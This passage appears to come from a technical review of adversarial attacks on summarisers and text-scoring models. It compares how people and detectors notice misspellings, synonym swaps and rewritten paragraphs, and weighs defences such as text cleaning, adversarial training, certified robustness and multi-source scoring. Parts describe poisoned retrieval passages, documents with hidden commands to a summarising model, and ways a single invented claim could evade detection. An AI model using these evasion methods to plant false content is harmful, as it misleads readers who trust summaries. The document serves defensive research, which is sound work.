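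The samples are also small. All the percentages fit a total of 29 answers per attack. If that is the total, the 50% for BERT-Attack is four people out of eight. Lin and colleagues call it the stealthiest of the five attacks. The second test supports this claim better, since only about two of the 26 people who gave an answer found the right paragraph.

Even with undecided participants counted, misspellings and stray punctuation were still much easier to find in the second test than any of the larger changes. About 83% of all participants found the right paragraph for misspellings, and about 62% did for stray punctuation. A misspelt word looks wrong even to someone who has never seen the original. BERT-Attack's substitutes are ordinary words that fit their sentences, so a reader may have no reason to question them, even if they make a claim false.

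The style attack is an unusual example of a large change because biblical language is out of place in a scientific paper. Lin and colleagues suggest that a more plausible academic style would be harder to notice. If so, the 73% figure reflects the choice of style more than the amount of rewriting.

### Detectors based on word frequency

Automatic detectors also look for particular kinds of oddness. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector based on the tendency of synonym attacks to insert rare words. The detector replaces each rare word with a more common word of similar meaning, and flags the text if a classifier then becomes much less confident in its original answer.

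In one of their examples, an attack on a favourable film review changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the classifier labelled the review negative with 56.3% confidence. After the detector changed both words back, the classifier labelled the review positive with 99.9% confidence. Such a large drop in confidence in the negative label reveals the attack.

On long film reviews, the detector caught 76% to 92% of successful attacks, depending on the method, and wrongly flagged 9.3% of unaltered texts. On shorter texts, it caught 57% to 75% and wrongly flagged 11.4% of unaltered ones. Mozes and colleagues also tried limiting attacks to substitutes as common as the original words, which made the attacks considerably weaker because fewer words were available. This trade-off between damage and detection depends on how rare the new words are, and it can arise without changing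 more words.

Rare words alone are not a sign of an attack. On the long reviews, the substitutes from PWWS, one of the synonym attacks, were typically about 12 times rarer than the words they replaced, while synonyms chosen at random were about 67 times rarer. This is further reason to doubt Chen and colleagues' view that SummAttacker works because BART understands rare words poorly.

A summariser has no single label whose confidence can fall, so the method would need changes before it could protect one. A detector could compare the summaries from before and after the replacements, but it would have to allow for ordinary variation between runs. The method also has no changed words to detect if an attacker only moves a paragraph.

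### Why false-alarm rates need care

Because most documents are genuine, a detector that wrongly flags only 10% of them can still give mostly false warnings. Suppose it also catches 80% of altered articles. In a test set with equal numbers of altered and genuine articles, 11% of its warnings would be false, but this rises to 93% if only one article in a hundred is altered.

Some papers use "false positive rate" to mean the share of warnings that are false, rather than the share of clean texts flagged. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) uses the term this way for a detector that compares several classifiers, and reports an average detection rate of 89% and false positive rates of 21% and 26% for two models. These false positive rates would be far higher in a collection with few altered texts.

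The same paper's detector caught TextBugger, which alters characters and words, 10.5 percentage points more often than SEAs, which rewords text by rules meant to preserve its meaning. The attacks differ in more than the size of their changes, but this is another case where rewording was harder to detect than tampering with individual words.

### Perplexity, from single words to passages

Perplexity is the most common automatic test because it needs no knowledge of the attack. Within a single attack, perplexity can increase with the size of the change. It rose far more when Seq2Sick changed about five words of a short news item than when the attack changed two or three, though the attack also had a harder goal when it changed more words.

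Perplexity averages over tokens, so a small change to a long document can vanish. Suppose that an ordinary token has a negative log-probability of 3 and a strange one has 12:

perplexity of 1,000 ordinary tokens = e³ ≈ 20.1

perplexity with one strange token = e³·⁰⁰⁹ ≈ 20.3

perplexity of the 10 tokens around it = e³·⁹ ≈ 49.4

A short altered passage can stand out even when the document as a whole looks normal. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a detector that slides a ten-token window along the text and flags the text if any window's score exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to flag no more than 5% of unaltered texts. They tested it on language models' answers rather than source documents, but the method would work on either. They also asked people to spot the attacks and found that detection rates varied little from person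 to person, which they took as a sign that some attacks are inherently harder to see than others.

Detection with a window depends on how strange the strangest ten tokens are, so five awkward words in a row could be easier to catch than 50 fluent new sentences. Genuine documents also contain strange stretches, such as foreign names and chemical formulas. Longer documents have more of them, so a threshold set on short texts would cause more false alarms on long ones.

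Tests on whole passages suggest that perplexity is unlikely to detect them reliably. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), attackers plant false passages in a collection that a question-answering system searches. A perplexity threshold low enough to catch most of the planted passages also flagged a large share of the clean ones. The researchers suggest this is because GPT-4, which writes fluently, wrote the main part of each planted passage. It is unclear how they calculated perplexity, because the "model" they name, cl100k_base, is a tokeniser and cannot estimate how likely a word is. But their explanation is plausible, since perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not whether it is true.

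Detectors of machine-written text might flag a paragraph that a language model has rewritten, even if its perplexity is ordinary. Lin and colleagues doubt that such detectors would catch the small edits in their own attacks, because the detectors are trained to separate human from machine writing, but they did not test this. For a rewritten paragraph, even a correct warning that a machine wrote it would not be evidence of tampering, because many honest authors now use language models to polish their prose.

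### Tracing the whole trade-off

The planted passages in *PoisonedRAG* were independent texts, and Lin and colleagues' style attack rewrote sentences one at a time. Neither experiment tested a paragraph that an attacker had rewritten to fit the rest of its document. Measuring the full trade-off for summarisers would require an experiment that records both damage and detection on the same altered documents.

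Such an experiment could start with a few hundred news articles and several kinds of change: homoglyphs, synonyms, paraphrased sentences, moved paragraphs, and rewritten paragraphs with every dependent sentence adjusted. Each kind would be tested at several sizes, such as 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the sentences, with no upper limit that would make the larger sizes identical. The researchers would record every measure of size, because the result could depend on which one is used.

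To measure damage, the researchers would count false or missing statements in the summaries, with the usual controls for variation between runs and for random edits. To measure detection, they would give the altered articles to readers who have the original, readers who do not, and automatic detectors. No reader should see two versions of the same article unless the task is to compare them. Readers without the original should first answer ordinary questions about the article and have a chance to report anything strange. Only then should they learn that someone may have altered it. The researchers would use unaltered articles to measure the false-alarm rate, and could set every automatic detector to the same rate, such as 5%.

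The groups would have to be much larger than in Lin and colleagues' study. Researchers would need nearly 400 independent judgements per condition to distinguish a detection rate of 40% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence.

They could then plot damage against detection for each kind of change. If Li is right, damage and detection should both rise with size for every kind of change, and the curves should lie close together. The curves should lie far apart if oddness matters more than size. In that case, a consistent rewritten paragraph could do more damage than a few misspellings, even though fewer readers notice it.

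## Which defences work against coherent changes?

A defender who fails to detect an altered passage can still try to limit its effect on the summary. Cleaning the text, training the summariser on altered documents and masking random words all rely on the document alone. If someone rewrites the bridge report so that it consistently blames the council for the cracks, a faithful summary will blame the council too. Correcting that summary requires outside information, such as a second source.

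### Cleaning the text first

Replacing homoglyphs with the letters they imitate undoes the attack completely if the cleaning program recognises them. Standard Unicode normalisation does not recognise them. It converts characters to a single form only when Unicode, the system that assigns each character a code, treats them as equivalent. *Data interference* (2025), a study of how such characters distort research on collections of text, describes two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers cases such as "é", which a computer can store as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. Compatibility equivalence covers looser matches, such as a full-width "A" and an ordinary one. The Cyrillic and Latin "a" are equivalent in neither sense, because they are different letters that look alike.

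The cleaning program in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), built for a detector of machine-written text, first uses a table to replace lookalike characters from Cyrillic, Greek and decorative alphabets. It then standardises quotation marks and dashes, strips accents and deletes invisible characters. Cleaning documents just before the detector read them was an effective defence, but cleaning the training data as well removed altered examples that the detector could have learned from. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) also proposes normalising text before tokenisation.

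Neither paper covers summarisers, but the benefit should carry over, because a summariser that receives the original letters will produce its usual summary. The defence matters because homoglyphs were the only small change that still worked well on chatbots in Thota and Nilizadeh's tests. The main risk is damage to genuine text. A table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would garble a Russian quotation, and stripping accents changes the meaning of words in many languages.

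Spelling correction involves more guesswork. One of the noisy documents that Chen and colleagues gave to summarisers, about a fatal stampede in Zambia, contains "stadiom" and "popints", which a corrector can fix with a dictionary. It also contains "lick of illumination" for "lack of illumination" and "fun" for "fan". These are real words, so the corrector has to use the rest of the sentence to detect the errors. It might also wrongly change an unusual name.

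Other cleaning methods can be used without knowing what kind of damage to expect. *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise* (Krishna, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studied noise from faulty text extraction and data processing. The noise lowered summarisers' scores by up to 12 ROUGE-1 points, and removing it recovered as many as 11. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) instead masks random parts of a text and refills them before a classifier reads it, which can remove an attacker's odd word without identifying it. This would be dangerous for a summariser, because if "March" is masked in the bridge report, the refilled text may give the wrong month for the reopening.

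None of these defences helps against a fluent false passage. They can remove extraction debris because it does not look like part of the article, but an attacker writes a false passage to fit in with the text around it.

### Training on altered documents

Chen and colleagues designed a defence called DASum to accompany SummAttacker, their word-replacement attack. DASum trains BART on both original and altered documents, and the model has to produce the same human summary from either. The training objective has four parts:

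- predicting the human summary from the original document
- predicting it from a copy that SummAttacker has altered
- predicting it from the original while something disturbs the decoder's internal states
- keeping the predictions under these conditions close to one another

The disturbance works as follows. During training, a decoder normally reads the correct earlier words of the summary before predicting the next one. DASum also builds a blurred version of each word by averaging the vectors of all the words in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability that the model gives them. It runs both versions through the decoder and mixes them at a randomly chosen layer:

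mixed state = 0.7 × state from the correct words + 0.3 × state from the blurred words

DASum is designed to prepare the decoder for the drift that attacked documents cause. This seems to work, since the average distance between the final-layer states for original and attacked documents is 1.9 in DASum, compared with 2.5 in BART.

These are the ROUGE-1 scores on documents that SummAttacker had altered:

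| Model | Gigaword | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 35.23 | 36.45 |
| SSTIA, the best earlier model | 36.55 | 37.49 |
| DASum | 38.15 | 42.17 |
| DASum without altered documents | 36.71 | not reported |
| DASum without mixed states | 37.36 | not reported |

Chen and colleagues report that DASum's scores also fell the least under attack, which suggests that its higher scores don't just reflect better summarising in general. The test used the same attack as the training, so it doesn't show how well DASum resists other attacks. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that they tested only word-level changes and leave changes to sentences and documents to later work.

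In one example, SummAttacker changed "wildfire" to "bonfire" in the report about the ski resort of Sun Valley, but DASum's headline still used "wildfire". This raises its ROUGE score, because the human headline also uses "wildfire". But the altered report mentions only a bonfire, so the headline does not match the document it summarises. DASum may have produced "wildfire" because the report mentions evacuated homes, which a bonfire would be unlikely to explain. Training also directly encourages the mistake, because the target remains the original summary however the document is altered. This is harmless when the replacements are true synonyms, but replacements that change the facts train the model to disregard its source.

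Extending the method to whole passages would make this worse. A trainer would have to show the model a report that blames the council and reward a summary that blames lorries. A model that learned to do this would also summarise unaltered documents unfaithfully.

*AdvSumm* (2025) shifts the summariser's internal vectors during training instead of generating altered documents, because attacking a model that writes one token at a time takes too many runs. It is meant to stop small changes, such as a different personal name, from producing a biased summary. The method limits the size of each shift to preserve the meaning, so it too is designed for small changes.

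### Training the model to keep facts apart

*FRSUM* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes training summarisers against a different error, confusing facts within an unaltered source. Suppose a summary of the bridge report begins "Repairs will cost". The correct continuation is "£2 million", but the report also contains "£1 million", the county's share. Wu and colleagues take a name or number from the human summary, treat the source's other names and numbers as wrong candidates, and count a failure if the model prefers any of them at any step. BART failed in 26.7% of cases on XSum and 29.0% on CNN/DailyMail.

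FRSUM adds a penalty to the usual training whenever a wrong candidate comes too close to the right one:

penalty = max(0, log p(wrong) − log p(right) + γ)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each candidate, and γ is the required margin. Before calculating the penalty, FRSUM also shifts the encoder's output in the direction that most reduces the probability of the right fact, so the model learns to give that fact a higher probability than the other candidates despite the shift.

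After this training, BART's failure rates were only slightly lower, at 24.3% and 27.5%. Human evaluation of another model, T5, gave better results. Two annotators checked 100 summaries from each collection, and the average number of factual errors fell from 103.5 to 92.5 on XSum and from 30 to 17.5 on CNN/DailyMail. The errors that FRSUM targets fell by 49.1% on CNN/DailyMail and by 17.5% or 18.4% on XSum (the paper gives both figures). It is odd that these errors nearly halved on CNN/DailyMail when T5's failure rate there fell only from 37.5% to 36.4%, but with so few errors to count, chance may explain some of the difference.

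FRSUM might help if an attacker adds a true paragraph about a second bridge with its own repair costs, because the summariser would have to keep the two sets of figures apart. Wu and colleagues did not test this. If the attacker instead changes the cost of repairing Marl Bridge from £2 million to £3 million throughout the source, FRSUM should make the model more likely to repeat the false figure, because the method treats the source as correct.

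### Retraining on paraphrases

To test retraining as a defence against the paraphrase attack, Li mixed altered XSum articles into PEGASUS's training data in various proportions, using either paraphrases or the output of one of the four other attacks. The retrained model's performance on ordinary articles improved moderately when altered articles made up less than about 30% of the data, but worsened above that. Li measured resistance to attack for proportions up to 40%, and reports that training on altered articles made the model more resistant for every attack method, with paraphrases helping most. Between 30% and 40%, therefore, any extra resistance came with worse summaries of ordinary articles.

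The thesis plots these results as curves without giving the values in the text. It is also unclear whether each retrained model was tested only on the attack it had trained on. Inexact paraphrases might explain some of the decline. If a paraphrase drops a fact that the human summary includes, as the Lake Enigma paraphrase could easily do, training on that pair rewards the model for adding a fact that its source does not contain. Checking the paraphrases before training would show whether the 30% limit comes from the method or from bad examples.

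### Does training on one attack protect against another?

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this directly, though on models that score text rather than on summarisers. They studied three kinds: retrievers, which search a large collection for passages relevant to a query; rerankers, which sort the passages found; and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during its training. The scores make a successful attack easy to define. For example, inserting a random, unrelated sentence into a relevant passage counts as a success if it raises the passage's score.

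The table gives the success rate of these insertions after different kinds of training:

| Trained on | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.33% |
| Simple character and word edits | 29.5% | 23.0% | 1.79% |
| Word swaps chosen by gradients | 30.2% | 21.8% | 2.04% |
| Shifted word vectors | 28.2% | 20.1% | 1.99% |
| Paraphrases | 29.6% | 21.1% | 2.23% |
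| Inserted text | 10.2% | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| All of these except paraphrases | 10.4% | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training on word edits barely reduced the success of inserted sentences, and made the reranker slightly more vulnerable to them. Training on inserted text worked far better against inserted sentences, but its effect on other attacks varied. After this training, simple character and word edits fooled the reranker in 96.2% of cases, up from 94.2%, and the reward model in 85.0%, down from 93.3%.

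These high rates partly reflect a generous attack budget of up to 512 rounds of edits, with 256 candidates in each, so Tamber and colleagues also counted the rounds needed. On the reranker, combined training raised the average number of rounds for simple edits from 122 to 273. The reranker's average score on its normal task rose slightly, from 61.5 to 62.4.

Tamber and colleagues left paraphrase training out of the combination because it did so little. None of their attacks used paraphrases, though, so their result shows only that paraphrase training gives little protection against other attacks. It may still protect against paraphrase attacks, as Li's experiment suggests.

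A summariser could learn to ignore random sentences in a similar way, since a sentence from an unrelated encyclopedia article clearly doesn't belong in a summary of the bridge report. But a coherent insertion, such as a paragraph about two postponed inspections, would be relevant to the closure, and a good summariser should consider mentioning it. A trainer would have to know the paragraph was false to label it as one to ignore, and the model would still have no way to recognise the next false paragraph.

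### How many words can a guarantee cover?

Certified robustness replaces testing with proof. *AdaptDel* (2025) states the guarantee for a text classifier f:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within r edits of x

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The guarantee covers every possible attack of that size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Checking every possible edit would take far too long, so these methods use randomly altered copies of the text. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a version that deletes tokens at random, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extended it to tasks with more than two labels. Both delete each token with a fixed probability, classify what remains, repeat this many times and return the most common label. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same idea to ranking models but hides words instead of deleting them. The attacker's few chosen words are unlikely to all remain visible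 at once, and those that do are usually too few to change the model's output.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a formula for masking from which we can work out how many words the guarantee covers. Let p be the share of masked copies of the original that get the correct label, β the chance of hiding any given word, and d the number of words that the attacker replaces. Then

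share correct after the attack ≥ p − (1 − βᵈ)

With probability βᵈ, the mask hides all d replaced words, so the masked copies of the two versions are identical and get the same label. In the worst case, the attacker changes the labels of all the remaining copies.

Suppose that p is 0.95 and β is 0.9, so each copy keeps about one word in ten.

| Words replaced | Guaranteed share correct |
|---|---|
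| 1 | 85% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 6 | 48% |
| 25 | 2% |

The correct label is certain to win only if its share stays above half, so the guarantee covers up to five replaced words, but the last paragraph of the bridge report has 25. To cover a complete rewrite of that paragraph with the same p, the program would have to hide about 97.7% of the report's words. A typical copy would then show only two of the 84 words, and no classifier could reach 95% accuracy on two random words of a news report.

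Moving a paragraph can exceed the edit-distance limit without changing any words. Edit distance has no single operation for a move, so putting the repairs paragraph before the detours paragraph counts as deleting 23 words and reinserting them, which takes at most 46 edits.

Summaries add another difficulty, because there is no fixed set of labels to vote on. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with altered training data, notes that changing one generated token affects every later one. A guarantee that the text stays identical would also count harmless rewordings as failures. The paper instead considers a guarantee that the output stays outside a harmful set defined in advance. For the bridge report, this set could be all summaries that give a reopening date other than March.

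But a guarantee against every one-word edit would be harmful in itself, because it would also cover the change from "March" to "May". If the council postponed the reopening and a journalist corrected the report, the certified summariser would have to keep giving the old month. A topic classifier avoids this problem, since changing one word should rarely change an article's topic from politics to sports. Such guarantees therefore suit a summary's general subject much better than its facts.

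### Comparing sources with one another

A system that reads several sources can check a suspicious claim against the others. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* describes such a system, called Truthful Text Summarization (TTS), which scores the sources before writing the final summary:

1. It divides the sources at random into two groups and writes a draft summary of each group.
2. It splits each draft into single claims, such as "The bridge will reopen in March".
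3. It tests every source on the claims from the other group's draft and records whether the source supports, contradicts or does not address each claim. A source therefore cannot choose the claims that decide its own score.
4. It scores each source by how informatively it agrees with the others.
5. It discards sources that score below a threshold and summarises the rest.

Simple agreement would be a poor score, because sources that contradict everything would agree perfectly with one another. TTS corrects for this by comparing two rates of agreement:

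score = agreement on the same claim − agreement on two different claims

Suppose two honest sources support the same three of six claims and contradict the other three. Their views match on every claim. If we compare one source's view of a claim with the other source's view of a different claim, they match only 40% of the time, so the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Two sources that contradict every claim always match in both comparisons, so they score 0. Scores in practice are much lower than 0.6, because sources leave many claims unaddressed and most claims may be true.

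The main experiments used questions from the Natural Questions and ClashEval collections. For each question, the researchers generated four reliable documents, one that was correct but very short, and two that supported a wrong answer. Of these last two, the "deceptive" one was a plausible article with invented details, and the "adversarial" one also contained commands to the summarising model.

The table gives the share of summaries with the correct answer. The "majority claims" method writes an ordinary summary, then rewrites it using only the claims that most sources support. The last row comes from a smaller test on real web pages.

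| Questions | Ordinary summary | Majority claims | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 25.1% | 38.6% | 72.3% |
| ClashEval | 15.6% | 38.4% | 77.1% |
| Real web pages | 46.3% | 46.3% | 65.9% |

On Natural Questions, the average TTS score was between 0.103 and 0.108 for the reliable documents, 0.033 for the adversarial one and 0.016 for the deceptive one. The filter's threshold was 0.06. The deceptive document matters most here because it is the closest to a coherent false passage, and it scored lowest. However, the short but correct document averaged only 0.039, so the filter would usually discard it too.

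The setting was favourable, however, because all four reliable documents were paraphrases of one reference passage, written with instructions to keep every fact, so they were bound to agree. Independent reporters would differ more. The mathematical guarantees also assume that sources err independently, and the paper suggests removing near-duplicates first to protect this assumption. Here, removing texts with the same meaning might have left only one of the four reliable documents.

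Real web pages were harder to separate. Truthful pages averaged between 0.049 and 0.065, and the deceptive source averaged 0.047. Three of the four truthful averages would have fallen below a threshold of 0.06. The adversarial page, to which the researchers had added hidden commands, was clearly lower at 0.021, so TTS's better accuracy in this test may come mostly from removing the commands. The sample was also small, with 43 questions. The percentages fit 41 judged answers, in which case TTS got only eight more right than an ordinary summary.

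### Collusion, lone sources and small lies

The researchers also tested TTS against four colluding sources that contradicted every claim, and lowered the threshold to 0.01. Under a simple majority score, the colluders scored above 0.9 and the truthful sources below zero. TTS gave the colluders 0.0006 or less and the truthful sources about 0.03. With TTS, summaries were correct for 74.2% of questions, compared with 9.5% with the majority score and 7.7% with no filter.

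These colluders are easy for TTS to catch, because contradicting everything conveys no information. Colluders who tell one consistent false story would instead support the claims that fit it and contradict those that don't, just as honest sources do with the truth. If ten sources claim one thing and an equally credible one claims the opposite, the paper concedes that agreement alone gives no reason to prefer the lone source. An attacker who plants several documents, as in the DiscourseFlip experiments on question answering, could therefore get the honest sources discarded. TTS could also discard a journalist who is the first to report a correction.

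The paper suggests giving more weight to sources with a good reputation. This would let one reliable newspaper outweigh ten unknown websites, but an attacker who can edit the newspaper's article would benefit from the extra weight. With only one source, the method cannot produce a score because there is nothing to compare that source with.

An attacker can also add a claim that no other source mentions. TTS records the other sources as not addressing the claim, so it does not lower the score, and if the document passes the threshold, the final summary may include the claim. This is sensible for honest sources, which often have details that others lack. But the haulage firm could exploit it by publishing an accurate account of the closure with one invented sentence about postponed inspections, which no other source would contradict.

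Even when other sources contradict a false claim, it may barely lower its source's score. The strongest guarantee covers only sources that misreport at least a chosen share of claims, because the researchers regard smaller deviations as indistinguishable from noise. Halving that share requires about four times as many claims. A document that gets 19 claims right and only the reopening date wrong could keep a high score.

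Each question with seven sources cost about $0.07 and used roughly 174,000 input tokens. The researchers suggest running TTS on a sample of questions to build reputations for sources. This would reduce the cost, but an attacker could earn a good reputation by publishing accurate articles for a while before inserting a false one.

### Shuffling sources and tracing claims

Presenting sources in random order takes little computation and can defend against attacks that depend on position. With n documents, the attacker's document has a one in n chance of coming first, wherever the attacker tried to put it. A more thorough system could write n summaries, each with a different document first, and keep the claims that appear in most of them. The evidence for combining summaries this way is indirect. Ma summarised groups of three articles in all six orders and found small differences in meaning,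 but did not combine the summaries.

Shuffling does not help if the model would include a false claim wherever it appeared, or if an attacker moves a sentence within one article. Shuffling the sentences as well would make the article incoherent, and in the experiment by Alessa and colleagues it made Llama-3-8B change the framing of reviews more often.

Tracing links each claim in the summary to the passages that support it. It would have exposed the claim in PEGASUS's summary that the Viking burial site might be cursed, because no passage supports it. A planted claim is supported by the attacker's passage, so tracing links to that passage rather than flagging the claim as unsupported. The link can still help a reader, who may notice that only the haulage firm's article mentions postponed inspections, or that the passage is missing from an earlier version of the article.

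The majority-claims method in the TTS experiments partly tests tracing, since it checks each claim in a finished summary against all the sources. It improved accuracy on the two generated collections but not on real web pages. One likely reason is that it can only delete unsupported claims from the first draft, so it cannot restore a correct answer that the attacker's document has already displaced.
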